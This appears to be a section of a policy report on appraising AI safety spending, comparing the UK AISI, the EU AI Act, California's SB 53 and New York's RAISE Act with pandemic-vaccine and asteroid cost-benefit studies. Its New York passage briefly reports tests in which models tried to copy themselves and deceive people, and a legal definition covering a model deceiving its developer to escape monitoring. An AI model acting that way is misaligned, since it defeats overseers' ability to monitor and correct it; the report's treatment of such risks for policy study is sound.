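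On these timescales, a first review after three years is too late. The Thames plan suggests a better design, because its timetable can change as the river does. A safety programme could hold a review each time METR's measure quadruples. At the current pace, that would be about every seven months, or five times in the first three years. Each review would check whether the method still worked on the newest models. The programme could then stop funding a method in the second year if it had failed on two generations in a row, and give more money to methods that still worked while there was time to use it.

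## How AI safety measures and similar programmes have been appraised

No published appraisal of an AI safety body or an AI law appears to put a money value on preventing a catastrophe. The European Commission's assessment of the EU's AI Act, the California legislature's analyses of its AI safety law, the text of New York's equivalent and British ministers' statements about AISI all lack such a figure. Where officials gave figures, they estimated costs and described the danger in words. Economists who appraised pandemic vaccines faced a similar difficulty, but they could put a money value on both costs and benefits because they had data on four centuries of epidemics.

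### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI seems to have no published business case or evaluation. The National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page lists recent value-for-money reports on research infrastructure and research grants, but nothing on AISI. The science department's top official is personally accountable to Parliament for value for money, but the statement setting out this duty (DSIT, 2026) covers the department as a whole. HM Treasury reports that the government now consistently publishes business cases for major projects and programmes. That policy may not cover AISI, which is a directorate of the department rather than a separate project. AISI also works with the security services, so some of its reasoning may be secret.

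Ministers have instead described dangers, activities and the growth they hope for. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) mentions cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announces a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. When it announced AISI's new name, the government promised more public confidence in AI, wider use of it and so more economic growth (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Computer Weekly that the government works with developers to find and fix flaws before many people use a system.

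Officials could in principle estimate the monetary value of the economic growth, but that growth depends on AISI raising confidence in AI, and a test that exposes a serious danger should lower confidence. The flaws AISI finds are easier to count, though the value of finding them depends on how many the developer would have fixed anyway.

A government procurement notice for a £5 million research contract, published on Find a Tender, describes AISI's mission as minimising surprise from advances in AI. Officials could check progress by comparing the institute's forecasts with what models later did, but they would still have to put a value on avoiding a surprise.

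According to ITPro's *NAO slams mismanaged national cyber security programme*, auditors found that the Cabinet Office had not made a business case for its £1.9 billion cyber programme, and so had little idea how much money its goals required. AISI's budget has the same problem, since the ministers' reasons would support £30 million or £120 million a year as well as they support £60 million.

A break-even figure would at least give Parliament something to question. At £2.5 million per life and before discounting, each year's spending of £60 million breaks even if it prevents 24 expected deaths, which is equivalent to cutting the chance of the illustrative catastrophe by about 1 in 290,000. Estimating losses from fraud doesn't require such guesswork, because banks and police already record them.

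### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission published a much fuller appraisal in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. It compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system. It preferred binding rules for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

The Commission built up the cost to developers from the tasks that the rules would require, such as checking data, keeping records and informing users:

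> Cost of these tasks per system = €2,763 + €4,390 + €3,627, or roughly €10,000
>
> Part that companies would not have spent anyway = about two-thirds, or €6,000 to €7,000
>
> Share of an average system's €170,000 development cost = about 4% to 5%
>
> Cost if the rules covered all AI = 4% to 5% of €65bn, or about €3bn
>
> Cost if 5% to 15% of systems are high-risk = €100m to €500m

Outside checks on some of these systems would add about €100 million. Each member state would need between one and 25 staff to supervise compliance. The Commission estimated that having a person oversee a system would cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year, but it left this out of its totals.

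The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act gave no figure for the benefits comparable to its cost estimates. A table from the draft assessment, attached to the *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), marks "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable", which a note defines as impossible to calculate. It marks higher trust and wider use of AI as "Not directly quantifiable", meaning that calculating them would require much more data or many assumptions.

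The cost estimate also depends on many assumptions. Forecasts of European AI investment in 2025 ran from about €30 billion to €65 billion, and the Commission used the highest. It had to guess the share of high-risk systems because legislators had not yet decided which systems to include. The resulting range is wide, but it gave ministers and companies an estimate to debate.

The estimates extend only to 2025 and are not discounted. They also largely leave out catastrophe, since the Commission was mainly concerned with faulty products and unfair decisions. The EU added rules for the most powerful general-purpose models later, during negotiations, so the 2021 figures do not cover the part of the Act most relevant to preventing catastrophe.

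The Commission had no figure for safety but still had to compare options. It expected rules for all AI systems to bring greater safety benefits than rules for high-risk systems alone, but the wider rules would have cost €4 billion to €6 billion, compared with €200 million to €600 million. By rejecting them, the Commission in effect judged that the extra safety was not worth the additional cost of about €3.4 billion to €5.8 billion, plus the loss of the useful low-risk applications it expected those rules to block. That judgement may well have been right, but nobody had to defend the monetary value it implied for safety.

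The Commission could also have calculated how much harm its preferred rules would need to prevent to justify their cost. If preventing a death is worth €3 million, an illustrative figure, the high-risk rules would cover their maximum cost of €600 million by preventing 200 deaths, or an equivalent amount of injury and discrimination. Most people could form a view on whether that was likely.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft. It wanted a fuller set of options, clearer reasons for the list of banned practices, and a better account of the costs to small firms. It approved the second draft but complained that the Commission had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. The Board did not ask for an estimate of the harm avoided in either opinion, although in the first it did ask what success would look like.

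Critics also concentrated on costs. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), from the American technology think tank ITIF, warned of significant costs to businesses and consumers. A related group estimated that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute that had produced the underlying cost study, replied that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from nothing, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus a year's maintenance comes to about €400,000, the critics' figure. But a firm that already has such a system would avoid most of the cost, and the Commission had assumed that firms needing outside checks would have one.

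The cost to one firm could be €7,000 or more than 50 times that, depending on what it already does. Costs are easier to estimate than the damage from a catastrophe, but the estimates can still be uncertain.

### American state laws

Encina Advisors (2024) wrote an economic analysis of SB 1047, California's first attempt at an AI safety law, for the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The analysis counted 111,259 jobs, $24.0 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax in one "AI-related industry". These figures are 2023 totals for an industry code that covers research in engineering and the physical and life sciences as well as AI. An estimate of the bill's cost would also need the share of those jobs that the bill would drive out of California, which could be close to zero.

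Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it regulated models by size without regard to how people used them. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimates only what the bill would cost the state. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million.

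The committee gave the cost of running a courtroom, about $1,000 an hour, but no value for avoiding the events the bill addresses. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) defines these events as causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Disasters at that threshold are far smaller than the loss of a large share of the population, so insurers and engineers would have some experience with them.

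Before the final vote, the legislature moved incident reporting from the Department of Justice to the Office of Emergency Services. The final analysis still repeated the Justice Department's estimate, so even the estimate of the state's own costs may not match the law that passed.

The $2 million a year would be worth spending if the law cut the yearly chance of an event causing $1 billion in damage by at least 1 in 500. But the committee's figures leave out developers' costs. If those came to $20 million a year, an invented figure, the required cut would be about 1 in 45. Supporters told the legislature that the bill asked little more of companies than they were already doing voluntarily. If so, it would add little to companies' costs, but would not change their behaviour much either.

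The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers will share the cost of administering it, which spares the state budget, but society still bears the cost. In their memo, the sponsors based their case on specific warnings, including tests in which models attempted to copy themselves and deceive people, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law*. Such tests are evidence that a danger exists, but they don't show how much of it the law would remove.

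### Pandemic vaccines

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, appraised a plan to build vaccine factories before the next pandemic. The world would spend $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards. This would give it enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of starting production, about seven months sooner than if it waited for a pandemic to build the factories.

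They began with a record of 476 epidemics since 1600, of which 271 have usable data on deaths and duration. The long record shows how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones. To allow for modern medicine, they took the overall frequency from the most recent 20 years of data, seven of which had a detectable epidemic. If *i* is the number of deaths per 1,000 people in a year, their curve is:

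> Yearly chance of an epidemic at least as deadly as i = (7 ÷ 20) × 0.38 × [1 + 1.41 × (i − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113]^(−1 ÷ 1.41)

The 0.38 is the chance that an epidemic is large enough to leave a record, and the other numbers set how quickly the chance falls as epidemics get deadlier. The curve gives a yearly chance of about 1% for an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19.

They then put a monetary value on the harm, counting each death as $1.3 million, a worldwide average that rises by 1.6% a year with income. They estimated lost output from five past outbreaks, including the 1918 flu and COVID-19, and estimated lost schooling by applying its ratio to lost output during COVID-19. At a discount rate of 4%, future pandemics cost the world the equivalent of $712 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from deaths.

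To value the factories, Glennerster and colleagues counted only their benefits in the next serious pandemic. They allowed for vaccines that fail, and assumed that even successful ones would prevent only half of the harm that remained after other measures. They also compared the plan with rushing to build capacity once a pandemic starts, so their estimate excludes the benefits of vaccines that people would have received anyway.

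| Present value, $ billion | Build in advance | Build during the pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Costs, less rent from using the factories between pandemics | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Net benefits | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The extra spending has a benefit-cost ratio of about 15, but its large margin for error matters more. Building in advance remains the better choice until the chance of a pandemic is 20 times lower than estimated, or until vaccines prevent only 3% of the remaining harm instead of 50%. The illustrative AI programme fails the cost-benefit test if its effect is 11% smaller than expected, and the two camps in the debate about AI give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of more than 160.

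A country would gain from the plan even if it acted alone. The United States would gain $61 billion from its own programme, or $183 per person, and Brazil would gain $15 billion. Other countries would also benefit, because a country with its own factories competes less for scarce supplies. Each country therefore still has some reason to let others build first.

Glennerster and colleagues had only five outbreaks from which to estimate economic losses, and their fitted line puts COVID-19's yearly cost at about a third of the figure in their own data. The historical record of deaths also does not cover the worst cases, so they excluded any epidemic deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year. Extending the curve would have put the yearly chance of an epidemic killing a tenth of humanity at about 1 in 6,000, but no observations support the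 curve at that severity.

Without that cut-off, the yearly loss rises from $712 billion to almost $1.5 trillion, and the factories' net gain rises from $504 billion to about $1.3 trillion. More than half of the expected harm could come from pandemics worse than any in the record. The factories' benefits exceed their costs even when those pandemics are excluded, but an AI safety programme aimed mainly at catastrophe would lose most of its estimated benefit under a similar cut-off.

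### Asteroids

Asteroid detection is a closer parallel in one respect, because no recorded impact has killed a large share of humanity. Astronomers can still estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by counting the ones in nearby orbits and dating old craters. Suppose, in round numbers, that an impact with a yearly chance of one in a million would kill a quarter of the world's 8.2 billion people:

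> Expected deaths a year = 0.000001 × 2.05 billion = 2,050
>
> Value at $1.3m per life = about $2.7bn a year

If only the deaths of British residents are counted, at £2.5 million each, the expected loss from asteroid impacts is about £43 million a year. The benefit of a detection programme would be the part of this loss that it made preventable. Astronomers can measure what share of large asteroids a survey has found, and in 2022 NASA showed that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

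An analyst can put a monetary value on preventing an unprecedented catastrophe without a history of deaths if there is another way to measure how often it would happen and whether the remedy works. AI has no equivalent of a crater record or a count of objects in orbit. An institute can count the dangerous flaws it finds in models, but nobody knows what fraction of all such flaws it has found, or how many would have led to a disaster.

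### Costs in money, harm in words

The American states' cost estimates covered less than the Commission's because they left out developers' costs. None of the appraisals of AI measures put a monetary value on the harm avoided.

| Measure | Costs with a price | Avoided harm | Horizon and discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Its budget | In words | Neither given |
| EU AI Act, preferred rules | €200m to €600m for high-risk systems | "Not quantifiable" | To 2025, no discounting |
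| California SB 53 | $2m a year and $2.5m once, state costs only | In words | Budget years, no discounting |
| New York RAISE Act | None in the Act, which charges developers | In words | Neither given |
| Pandemic vaccine factories | $60bn, then $5bn a year | $539bn | Next serious pandemic, 4% |

Officials have good reasons for describing the harm in words rather than numbers. A developer's lawyers and engineers can estimate roughly how long a document takes to write, but no one has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. An invented probability in an official table may look as reliable as the salary costs beside it. Many people would also object to putting a price on discrimination or a wrongful arrest, however good the data. A committee set up to protect the state budget is doing its job when it reports only what the state will spend.

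The effort spent on an appraisal should also be proportionate to the size of the programme. Commissioning a model of human extinction would have been excessive when California was only hiring eight people. The Green Book defines value for money broadly, so written arguments have a place even in a well-funded appraisal.

But because the harm was left unquantified, the EU's reviewers and critics focused on the costs, where there were figures to dispute. A minister who sees €500 million beside "Not quantifiable" may treat the second entry as zero, or as unlimited if already worried. A description of the harm without figures can't show whether a safety budget is too small or too large.

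Break-even analysis would have avoided the need to invent a probability. For the EU, California and AISI, it would have taken a few lines of arithmetic with figures already in official use.

Some of the new laws may also produce better evidence. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and its emergency office must publish yearly summaries from 2027. New York requires reports within 72 hours and will publish its first summary in 2028. New York's definition of an incident includes cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. Over time, these reports could show how often small failures happen and how much rarer serious ones are.

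Glennerster and colleagues used small epidemics to estimate the frequency of large ones. This method works if large events are bigger versions of small ones. That may be a fair assumption for AI-assisted fraud and cyber attacks, but a system that escapes human control could fail in a way unlike any earlier incident. AI models will also keep changing, so officials may not be able to combine an incident report from 2027 with one from 2030 as if both described the same hazard.
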